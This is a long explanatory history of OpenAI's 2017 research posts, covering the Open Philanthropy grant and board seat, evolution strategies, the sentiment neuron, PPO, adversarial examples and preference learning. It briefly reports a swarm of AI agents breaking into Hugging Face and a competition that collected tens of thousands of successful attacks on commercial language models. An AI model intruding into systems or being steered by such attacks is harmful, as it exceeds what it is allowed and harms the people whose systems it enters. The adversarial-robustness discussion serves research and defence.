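# OpenAI's blog in 2017: human preferences, self-play and Dota

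## OpenAI in 2017 and the Open Philanthropy grant

OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory. In 2017 it was still a small non-profit with no commercial product, and it announced its results on its own blog, usually with a video or some code alongside the technical paper. Some of that year's posts introduced methods that later AI systems depended on, such as training a program on people's judgements of its behaviour. Others drew more attention at the time, above all one about a bot that beat professional players of the video game Dota 2. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker worried about the dangers of advanced AI, promised the laboratory $30 million and took a seat on its board.

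Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had helped Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever to launch OpenAI. He sat on its board and pledged $1 billion in donations, according to a court filing by OpenAI (2025). Musk was the laboratory's biggest financial backer in 2017, according to Bloomberg's report on the later trial between them, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI had 60 full-time researchers and engineers, according to the slides of a talk by Salimans, Ho and colleagues, *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*. They described its aim as building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can outperform humans, and spreading the benefits widely. They argued that a laboratory at the forefront of research can "influence the conditions under which AGI is created". By the summer, OpenAI's leaders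 and Musk had agreed that a for-profit company should come next, according to OpenAI (2024), but the posts of 2017 all came from the non-profit.

| Month in 2017 | Subject | What OpenAI announced |
|---|---|---|
| February | Adversarial examples | Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a model get it wrong, and the known defences are weak |
| March | Evolution strategies | An old method of random search rivals standard reinforcement learning when many processors share the work |
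| April | Sentiment neuron | A network that learned only to predict the next character of product reviews has one unit that tracks whether a review is favourable |
| May | Baselines | Public code for standard reinforcement learning algorithms |
| June | Learning from human preferences | People choose between pairs of short clips, and their choices supply the reward |
| July | Proximal policy optimization | A simpler algorithm for reinforcement learning that avoids large, damaging updates |
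| August | Dota 2 | A bot beats professionals at the one-on-one game |
| October | Competitive self-play | Simulated bodies learn to wrestle and dodge by playing against copies of themselves |

### Reinforcement learning, with Breakout as the example

Most of these posts concern reinforcement learning, which means training a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Salimans and colleagues called it "the right problem" but doubted that the field had excellent algorithms for it yet. In the Atari game Breakout, for example, the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. The player earns points for each brick broken and loses a life when the ball gets past the paddle.

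A program that learns Breakout usually consists of a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable values called parameters, adds up the products, applies a simple curve or cut-off to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. For Breakout, the input is the pixels of the last few frames, and the output is a probability for each joystick action: move left, move right, launch the ball or do nothing. This function from observations to actions is called the policy. Nobody tells the network what a ball or a paddle is, and its parameters start out random, so at first the paddle moves erratically and misses nearly every ball.

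Training needs a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour. Breakout comes with one, since the program can count the points it gains at each step. The goal is to find parameters that maximize the expected total r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number just below 1, which makes early points count slightly more than late ones. Policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, play many games with the current policy and compare the points that followed each move with the usual number from such a position. They then adjust the parameters slightly to make the better moves more probable and the worse ones less so, and repeat the process.

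It is hard to work out which move produced the points. The ball takes many frames to travel from paddle to brick, and by the time the points arrive the program has made dozens of further moves, most of them irrelevant. The program can separate the useful moves from the rest only by averaging over a great deal of play, and programs of that period often needed tens of millions of frames to learn to play one game well. A deeper difficulty is that the program learns to raise the score, whatever its designer had in mind. In Breakout, raising the score is nearly the same as doing what the designer wants, but for many tasks nobody can write down a score that captures what they want. The OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano took up this problem in their preference-learning work that June.

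Researchers in 2017 tested most new algorithms on two test beds, a collection of several dozen Atari games and a physics simulator called MuJoCo. On Atari, the same algorithm had to learn each game separately from the pixels. In MuJoCo, it learned to move a jointed body, such as a two-legged runner or a rough humanoid, by observing positions and speeds and choosing how hard to turn each joint. Its actions there were continuous quantities, whereas an Atari player has a few buttons. A typical MuJoCo reward was forward speed minus a penalty for effort. Both test beds were cheap and let laboratories compare results. They were also easier than most real-world settings because they offered unlimited retries and an exact score.

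### The terms of the grant

OpenAI approached Open Philanthropy first, asking for money for safety research. The funder proposed a different arrangement, which Open Philanthropy (2017) described in a long public note that March. It would give $10 million a year for three years as general support, not tied to a particular project. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee the laboratory's work on safety and governance. The same terms appear in the records of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose fortune funded most of Open Philanthropy's giving.

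Open Philanthropy thought general support for OpenAI was probably good in itself, but it made the grant mainly for the partnership, and especially for the chance to influence how OpenAI handled safety. It wanted to be close to one of the few organizations outside universities and government that were openly trying to build transformative AI, meaning AI with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution, and that also led the research and employed the best people. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, fit this description. A third organization, Vicarious, published too little for Open Philanthropy to judge. Open Philanthropy expected that researchers at such organizations could do safety work effectively, that their standing would make the work respectable, and that they would have a voice in policy if transformative AI came near.

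Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week for all-hands and other meetings. He expected to argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) where there was promising work to do, for intensive analysis of the policy problems AI might bring, and for high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to connect OpenAI with groups that already studied the risks of AI, such as the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford.

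Open Philanthropy acknowledged that readers would wonder about the size of the grant and that it could not explain all of its reasoning. The reasoning it gave was largely about unlikely outcomes with very large effects. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. Because planning more than ten years ahead was hard, it preferred a close relationship that let it respond to events over funding one line of research. It also thought OpenAI's prominence in the field made it a good place from which to build a wider community concerned with safety. Open Philanthropy generally tried to avoid providing too much of an organisation's budget, and OpenAI had other large donors.

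OpenAI and Open Philanthropy had not always agreed. At its launch, OpenAI had stressed the importance of distributing AI broadly. Open Philanthropy thought this might be a good way to reduce risk, but that the opposite might also be true, for instance if institutions had to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent misuse or accidents. By March 2017, OpenAI had published material closer to that second view, and Open Philanthropy knew of no clear remaining disagreement, though it said it would not be surprised if new ones arose. It also saw their different starting points as a benefit of the partnership, because they would lead to useful argument.

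Open Philanthropy also planned to assess whether the partnership had changed anything concrete in OpenAI's activities or in the funder's own thinking, whether OpenAI was still among the few leading groups, and how far its leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy on the main risks. It planned informal reviews every year and a more thorough one at the end of the three years. Renewal would then depend on whether OpenAI looked like a significant force for reducing risk, or whether the funder's involvement was helping it become one.

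The note ended by disclosing that Amodei and Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (The couple married that August, according to the Wikipedia biography *Holden Karnofsky*.) The advisory role seems more troubling than the shared house, because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading laboratories. It did not make clear whether Amodei and Christiano contributed to that judgement.

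Open Philanthropy also funded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley that had worked on the dangers of advanced AI since long before OpenAI existed. In October 2017 MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of OpenAI's sum, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. This was a large increase on the previous year's $500,000, and it followed a very favourable review of one piece of MIRI's mathematics by an outside machine learning researcher. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research as a whole. It meant to cover about half of MIRI's budget, a much larger share than it provided of OpenAI's.

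### What the money bought

The writer Benjamin Hoffman was an early and sharp critic of the grant. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) answered people who had called the board seat cheap because $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars that OpenAI's backers had promised. He argued that if the money meant little to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, and the obvious candidate was the public backing of a funder known for taking AI risk seriously. He called the exchange one of "mutual validation". By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, and he feared that a newcomer deciding a year later where to give or work would take it for an endorsement.

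In the comments, a reader who writes as Aceso Under Glass and disclosed a friendship with someone close to both organisations asked what evidence there was that a well-funded laboratory with famous founders needed anyone's endorsement. Another pointed out that a billion dollars pledged is different from a billion already received, so $30 million might matter a good deal. Hoffman argued that if the sum was large by OpenAI's standards, then Open Philanthropy had substantially enlarged an organisation whose mission, in his view, increased the risk.

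The accounts support the commenter. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, about a quarter of its expenses, which puts the year's spending near $32 million. An instalment of $10 million would have covered almost a third of that. The premise that the price was trivial therefore looks wrong, and Hoffman's case has to rest on his second answer, about endorsement, which holds up better. Open Philanthropy itself had kept its first grant to MIRI small partly because a large one might suggest that it approved of MIRI more than it did.

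Since ChatGPT set off a commercial race, critics have often argued that the grant sped up AI. They say that the money let OpenAI run more experiments, and that because such research depends partly on luck, more attempts meant an earlier breakthrough. In a later online discussion, one participant on the funder's side, who had reviewed the messages from 2016 and talked to Karnofsky, disagreed. He or she said that OpenAI would certainly have existed without the grant. Most likely it would have run short of money sooner, and so set up its for-profit arm and raised its next round before 2019, when it actually did so. Or the original donors might have given more. A sceptic asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it had other ways to raise the money, and was told that young organisations routinely offer seats to major backers. By this account, Altman's attitude at the time was that Open Philanthropy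 was welcome to join, with no hard feelings if it declined.

That is testimony from an interested party about something that never happened, so it can't settle much. It does suggest that the money was replaceable, though the people may have been harder to replace. One defender of the grant thought its financial effect on the pace of AI was tiny, but guessed that the staff who had joined OpenAI out of concern about AI's long-term effects had brought advanced AI forward by between six months and three years. The grant was not responsible for most of those careers, but if it made OpenAI look like a sensible place for researchers with such concerns to work, that could easily have mattered more than the $30 million itself, for good or ill.

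Outsiders know little about what the board seat achieved. The participant who had talked to Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and had encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. The participant added that legal limits might prevent more detail and that one director's influence is hard to demonstrate on any board. Someone else remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes, but that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing them. Neither person named a decision that the seat had changed.

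Karnofsky defended the grant to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023. He accepted that faster progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought that OpenAI had also set useful precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also judged the grant separately from OpenAI's overall effect, because much of the grant's purpose was to gain a role in early decisions. The circulated transcript is garbled at his final verdict, so it is unclear whether he ranked the grant among the better ones his organisation had made or somewhere in the middle.

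### The end of the board seat and the missing review

Karnofsky left the board in the autumn of 2021. Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reports that he cited a potential conflict of interest, because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a rival AI company, with her brother Dario. OpenAI made no announcement, and the exact date is unknown, but his name disappeared from its website between October and November. The grant's three-year term had ended in 2020, more than a year before he left. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board that September, and Loeber infers that Karnofsky chose her as his successor. A reader of the timeline objected that, because the deal had expired, Karnofsky could have recommended her but had no power to appoint her.

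Toner was one of the four directors left on the board when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and she left the board soon afterwards. Some critics took this as proof that the seat had provided very little control. A defender replied that bettors at the time had thought it quite possible that Altman would stay out, and that a plan that comes close to working was not obviously a bad one when it was made.

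Open Philanthropy had publicly asked how it would judge the OpenAI grant, its largest on AI safety, but it never seems to have published the thorough review it had planned. Magnuson (2022), in *Did OpenPhil ever publish their in-depth review of their three-year OpenAI grant?*, searched and found neither a review nor any further grant to OpenAI. He suspected that Open Philanthropy had not found OpenAI to be a significant positive force, but admitted that this was speculation. The one direct answer he received was that OpenAI had had a for-profit arm since 2019 that could raise money from investors, so philanthropic money made less difference there. Either explanation could be true.

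Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded that July, he argued that some ways of reducing the risk are open only to a company at the frontier, such as developing safety measures cheap enough for competitors to copy. He said that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the people who remained would care less about the risk. This argument extends the reasoning behind the 2017 grant, when he proposed to influence a leading laboratory through weekly visits and a vote. He now works at such a laboratory, and his wife's share in it gives him a large financial interest in its success. The interviewers noted that this stake would keep people from seeing him as independent wherever he worked.

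Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in 2025 and directed more than $1 billion that year, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that its early bets on AI had "aged really well", and denied that it was "the Anthropic Foundation". He did not mention the OpenAI grant. The article's example was Redwood Research, a safety organisation that received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025. OpenAI called in Redwood the following summer, after a swarm of AI agents had broken into the developer site Hugging Face.

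In September 2026 Christiano, another member of the 2017 household, joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit to serve on the committee that oversees safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he hoped to help change this from inside. He asked people not to treat his joining as an endorsement, and wrote that they should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

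## Evolution strategies, the sentiment neuron and proximal policy optimization

### Evolution strategies

OpenAI published its work on evolution strategies (ES) on 24 March 2017. ES varies the network's parameters, whereas policy gradient methods vary the actions. It considers only the parameters, of which there may be a million, and the total score they produce, and ignores everything in between. Salimans and colleagues pointed out that, despite its name, the method has very little to do with biology.

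In each round, the program makes a number of copies of the current network, say 100, and adds a little random noise to every parameter of each copy. Each copy plays for a while, and the program totals its reward. The program then moves the original parameters slightly towards the copies that did well and away from those that did badly. If copy i has the parameters w + σεᵢ and the normalized score Aᵢ, the update is

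w ← w + (α / nσ) × (A₁ε₁ + A₂ε₂ + … + Aₙεₙ)

where n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the noise and α is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

Suppose a network has a single parameter w and the score f(w) = −(w − 0.5)², which peaks at w = 0.5. The parameter starts at 0, and noise of ±0.1 gives two copies, at 0.1 and −0.1, which score −0.16 and −0.36. Subtracting the average score and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +1 and −1. With α = 0.001, the update is 0.001/(2 × 0.1) × (1 + 1) = 0.01, so w moves to 0.01, towards the peak. With the raw scores, the same formula gives 1 before the multiplication by α, which is exactly the slope of f at w = 0. The program has found the slope from scores alone, without backpropagation, the standard procedure that works backwards through a network's layers to find how each parameter affects the result.

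The main attraction of ES was that many processors could share the work. When several machines run a policy gradient method, they have to send one another whole gradients, with one number for every parameter. In ES, the workers agree at the start on the seeds, or starting numbers, for their random number generators, so every worker can reproduce the others' noise exactly. After each round, each worker sends out only its score, and all of them can then compute the same update.

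Evolution strategies (ES) trained a simulated humanoid to walk in 10 minutes, using 1,440 processor cores on 80 machines. A3C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, took about 10 hours on 32 cores. ES was therefore about 60 times faster, but it used only about a quarter less computation, at 240 core-hours compared with 320.

ES also needed more data. On Atari, Salimans and colleagues gave it a billion frames per game, against 320 million for A3C, and it did better on 23 games and worse on 28. On Breakout it scored 9.5 points to A3C's 551.6. They estimated that ES needed 3 to 10 times as much data on Atari and at most 10 times as much on MuJoCo, though it needed less on some of the easier MuJoCo tasks. Each frame took less computation, because ES doesn't use backpropagation. ES also has a theoretical advantage in long games. A policy gradient estimate picks up some randomness from every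 action, so it gets noisier as the game gets longer, whereas ES adds its noise once, to the parameters.

ES works only if noise in the parameters changes the behaviour. In some Atari games, the noisy copies tended to repeat one action whatever was on the screen, until the researchers changed how the network scaled its inputs. ES scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player must get past several hazards to a key before scoring anything. A random network almost never reaches the key, though random actions occasionally do. A3C also did poorly on the game, averaging 53 points. Salimans and colleagues did not recommend ES where backpropagation can compute the exact gradient. In a preliminary test on recognizing handwritten digits, ES was up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation.

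### Evolution strategies for language models

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) showed that random search can handle the billions of parameters in a large language model, contrary to what researchers had long assumed. It used only 30 noisy copies of the model per round. The main test was Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. ES raised the score of a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best result from GRPO, a descendant of PPO explained below, was 32.5%.

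That margin has not held up well. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, ran the same puzzle on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3% for ES and 14.8% for GRPO on that model, but Abdi and colleagues got 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO. GRPO's score rose far more than ES's, so the original gap may largely reflect how each team set up GRPO. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, usually by 3 or 4 points and once by 22.

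Abdi and colleagues also found that ES damaged older skills. During training on Countdown, the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by about 10% from its best level, and it kept falling after the Countdown score had stopped improving. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. They attributed the difference to ES moving the parameters about a thousand times further than GRPO did. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) disagreed in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. They found that most of this movement has little effect on what the model does, that other skills largely survive under suitable settings, and that overfitting to a small training set better explains the earlier result. This seems plausible, because Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples and tracked one older skill in one model.

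Ba and colleagues found that GRPO brought larger gains when the model had one attempt at a problem, but ES did better when the model had 16 or 32 attempts and needed only one correct answer. In their easier setting, GRPO left the model worse than before training in 15 of 18 comparisons with 16 or 32 attempts. GRPO seems to concentrate the model on a few ways of solving a problem, while ES keeps more of them available.

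ES still often takes many GPU-hours, which means long waits without plenty of parallel hardware (*Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training*, 2026). In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) built each block of noise from two much smaller ones, which made training about a hundred times faster for large populations. They used up to a million copies, compared with at most 1,440 in the 2017 work. They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model, raising its score from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American school mathematics competition.

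*The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, November 2026) reported that a model can keep improving even when all 30 noisy copies score worse than the original. The one-parameter example shows how. At w = 0.49 the score is −0.0001, and the copies at 0.59 and 0.39 score −0.0081 and −0.0121. Both are worse than the original, but the copy at 0.59 is less bad, so the update moves w up by 0.01, exactly to the peak at 0.5. In a large model, noise of a given size hurts every copy by a similar amount, and the remaining differences between copies still indicate the better directions. Averaging the 30 copies then cancels much of the useless movement. When Dailey and colleagues followed only the best copy in each round, the model improved more slowly.

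### The sentiment neuron

OpenAI's next result, on 6 April 2017, came from a network trained without rewards. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. It read one character at a time and kept a running summary of the text in 4,096 numbers, called units. Training took a month on four graphics processors. The researchers wanted to know whether this low-level task would teach the network anything about the text's meaning.

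To find out, they left the network unchanged and trained a simple classifier on top, which used a weighted sum of the 4,096 units to judge whether a text was favourable. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews, it was right 91.8% of the time, compared with the previous best of 90.2% from a combination of 30 models. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier needed only 232 labelled sentences to match the earlier record, which had required 6,920.

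The researchers had trained the classifier with a penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero, and they noticed that it relied on surprisingly few units. On longer film reviews from IMDB, a cut-off on just one of these units gave 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. Radford and colleagues concluded that this unit held almost all the information the network had kept about sentiment.

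Radford and colleagues could also use the unit to steer what the network wrote. A model that predicts characters can write reviews by choosing one character after another. When they held the unit at +1, the network wrote praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it wrote complaints. The control was imperfect, and one supposedly negative review began "Great little item." They thought this might be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star ones.

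The results were weaker outside short product and film reviews. On a large set of Yelp reviews of businesses, the classifier reached 95.22% accuracy, slightly below the 95.64% of a much cruder method that used only common short phrases. The network was also poor at measuring how close two image captions were in meaning.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, challenged the importance of the sentiment unit. When they removed it, the classifier did only marginally worse and sometimes better. A classifier using 100 randomly chosen units could beat the sentiment unit. They also found that the network's summary depended heavily on the end of the text, a weakness that Radford and colleagues had suspected.

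Both sets of measurements can be right. The 2017 comparison showed that the other 4,095 units add little once the classifier has the sentiment unit, but those units could still contain much of the same information, as Donnelly and Roegiest's results suggest. The claim that one unit held nearly all the information about sentiment was therefore too strong. This does not affect the steering result, because removing a unit from a classifier does not test how the unit affects the text that the network generates.

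Later researchers have mostly looked for directions, which are weighted combinations of many units. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes many neurons in the small version of GPT-2 that contribute to a shared sentiment direction, including one that seems to respond to "however" after something negative. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), removing one such direction from Qwen3-8B lowered its score at identifying sentiment by 37.2 percentage points, while removing random directions did no comparable harm. These results suggest that the models represent sentiment compactly, though not necessarily in a single neuron.

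The training method had the larger consequence. OpenAI suggested that "simply training large unsupervised next-step-prediction models on large amounts of data" might be a good way to build systems that need few labels. It proposed bigger models, more varied text and a better memory for long passages. The first GPT model followed in June 2018, with Radford as lead author and Sutskever as a co-author. Like the earlier model, it learned to predict what comes next, but it used a transformer, a design that handles long passages better. The researchers trained it on several thousand books, then adjusted the whole network for each task. A year earlier, Radford and colleagues had called it unrealistic to expect a model trained on romance and fantasy novels to capture the exact sentiment of a review.

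### Proximal policy optimization and Baselines

On 20 July OpenAI returned to reinforcement learning with an algorithm that addressed a practical weakness of policy gradients, their sensitivity to step size. Learning is very slow if each update is too small, but an update that is too large can suddenly make the policy much worse. Because the policy also collects the next batch of data, it may then have little good play to learn from. An earlier algorithm, trust region policy optimization (TRPO), strictly limited how far each update could change the policy, but it was complicated and did not suit some common network designs. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, got a similar effect by changing the quantity that the program maximizes.

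Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses two numbers for each action. The advantage, A, measures how much better the action turned out than the usual result from that position. A second network, the critic, estimates the usual result. The ratio, r, is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. If an update raises the chance of moving the Breakout paddle left from 40% to 60%, then r = 1.5. PPO maximizes the average, over all the recorded actions, of

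min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) replaces any ratio outside that range with the nearest end of it. With ε = 0.2, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Advantage | Ratio | r × A | Clipped version | Smaller of the two | Effect on the action's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Nothing to gain by raising it further |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Full pressure to lower it again |
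| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Full pressure to raise it again |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Nothing to gain by lowering it further |

The formula therefore stops rewarding a change once it has gone far enough in the right direction, but still fully penalizes a change in the wrong direction. It does not strictly limit how far the policy can move, since an update for one action can also shift the probabilities of others. Because the formula no longer rewards large changes, the program can train on the same batch of play several times before collecting a new one, which ordinary policy gradients could not do safely.

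Schulman and colleagues first compared clipping with alternatives on seven MuJoCo tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best run got 1. PPO with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82. Without clipping or a penalty, the average was −0.39, mainly because one simulated body, the half cheetah, scored far worse than random. The best alternative, an adjustable penalty on changes to the policy, averaged 0.74. PPO also beat TRPO and other established algorithms on almost all of these tasks.

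The Atari results were more mixed. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with A2C, a close relative of A3C, and with ACER, a more complicated algorithm that reuses old experience. PPO had the highest average score over all of training in 30 of the 49 games, ACER in 18 and A2C in one. Over the last 100 episodes, ACER led in 28 games and PPO in 19. PPO learned faster, but ACER more often finished ahead. The case for PPO rested heavily on its simplicity, since it required changing only a few lines of an ordinary policy gradient program. OpenAI had already made it the default algorithm for its research, and used it for the wrestling and Dota agents.

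OpenAI released PPO as part of Baselines, its reference code for reinforcement learning algorithms. Reinforcement learning programs have many parts and are hard to debug, and a fault can go unnoticed because the program may still learn something. A researcher who compares a new idea with a poor copy of an old algorithm will overrate the new idea. Baselines gave researchers the same tested versions to compare against. The first release, in May, contained DeepMind's Atari algorithm, DQN, and three variants. The July release added PPO and TRPO, and OpenAI later updated it with ACER and with PPO2, a version of PPO for graphics processors that ran about three times faster on Atari. A2C and a related algorithm, ACKTR, followed in August.

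PPO's most important use turned out to be in training language models. The policy is the language model, and each action is its choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. PPO became the principal algorithm for training these models on a reward learned from people, according to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026). Its main drawback is the large amount of memory and computation that its critic adds. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) explains that in common implementations the critic is about as large as the language model.

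Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, removes the critic. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. ES applies the same normalization to its noisy copies. GRPO is otherwise largely the same as PPO, including the clipped ratio. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) states that GRPO and PPO differ only in how they calculate the advantage.

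In 2025, Qiu and colleagues called PPO and GRPO the two predominant methods for this kind of training. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) still described PPO's objective as the one modern training systems adopt. These are accounts of published research, and the leading companies may privately use other methods. Some alternatives depart further from PPO. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on people's choices between answers, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning phase, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes removing the clipping.

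## Adversarial examples and learning from human preferences

OpenAI presented two of its 2017 projects as safety research. One concerned adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered so that a model gets them wrong. The other trained agents on people's judgements of their behaviour.

### Adversarial examples

The best-known adversarial example is a photograph of a panda, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). With a faint pattern of noise added, the picture looks the same to a person, but an image classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (24 February 2017) included the panda and an altered photograph of a washing machine. Even after the altered photograph was printed on ordinary paper and photographed with a phone, a classifier labelled the washing machine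 a safe.

An attacker can find the noise by using backpropagation to calculate how changes to the pixels, rather than to the network's parameters, affect the probability of the wrong answer. The attack then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that makes that answer more probable. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this works because networks behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny changes add up. If the score for "gibbon" is roughly a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, shifting each value by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score will raise it by 1,500 times the average size of a weight. Random shifts of 0.01 would mostly cancel out, typically changing the score by only about four times the average size of a weight.

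On 8 February, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) reported in *Adversarial attacks on neural network policies* that changes too small for a person to notice also made trained game-playing agents perform much worse, regardless of the game or training algorithm. In Pong, for example, an attack could make the agent move its paddle down when it should have moved up.

Many defences fail because they only hide the gradient, the information about which way to push each pixel. Suppose a classifier that used to report 99.9% aeroplane and 0.1% cat now reports only "aeroplane". A tiny change to the picture no longer changes the output, so the attacker can't see which changes bring it closer to "cat". But the classifier still mistakes all the same pictures for cats. To find them, the attacker can train a substitute network on the classifier's answers and attack that, because adversarial examples for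 one network often fool another. OpenAI found that the two best defences of the time worked partly by hiding the gradient, although nobody had designed them to. One of them was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data with the correct labels.

OpenAI considered adversarial examples a good safety problem because researchers could start working on them immediately. The hardest questions in the field concerned agents much more intelligent than people, which did not exist, but simple models that anyone could download were already behaving in ways their designers had not intended.

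On 12 July 2017, Sutskever told Musk and Brockman in an email that a defence was starting to work on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. He wrote that OpenAI would "completely solve the problem of adversarial examples by the end of August". OpenAI later published the email.

Five days later, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017), a post on OpenAI's blog, announced a stronger attack. Other researchers had just argued that self-driving cars would be hard to fool because their cameras see each object from many distances and angles. Ordinary adversarial examples were indeed fragile. Athalye altered a picture of a cat so that a classifier took it for a desktop computer, but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the right answer. He then searched for a change that worked on average over random zooms, rotations, shifts and noise, and the resulting picture fooled the classifier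 under all of them. In the paper that followed, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), printed versions also fooled a classifier through a phone camera. A laboratory building a defence needs strong attacks to test it, so the two efforts were compatible, but the new attack made the August deadline look even more ambitious.

Nobody has solved the problem since. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write that networks are still "nowhere near as robust as human vision". They tested an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, and it was right 94.78% of the time normally and 0% under attack. Adversarial training has improved on this considerably. The most robust CIFAR-10 network that Bunzel (2026) examined in *VanillaBench* was right 93.6% of the time normally and 75.28%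 under attack, when the attacker could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The best ordinary networks reach 99.5% on unaltered pictures, so the protection also lowers accuracy somewhat.

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) reported in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that, on the more varied photographs of ImageNet, the accuracy of the best of four robust classifiers fell from 79.7% to 62.3% when the attacker could make changes half as large. They also generated images designed to make pairs of these classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. People mostly agreed with one another, but each classifier predicted their choices no better than chance on the images designed to make it disagree with another classifier.

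Language models have made the problem harder to define, because an attacker can type anything and there is no agreed test of whether an answer is harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) warned in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that another decade of work might achieve little. One public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on commercial models, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

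### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) starts with tasks such as cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, for which it is hard to write a reward function in terms of a robot's sensor readings. People can't always demonstrate the right behaviour either, especially when the robot's body is very different from theirs, but they can often recognize it when they see it.

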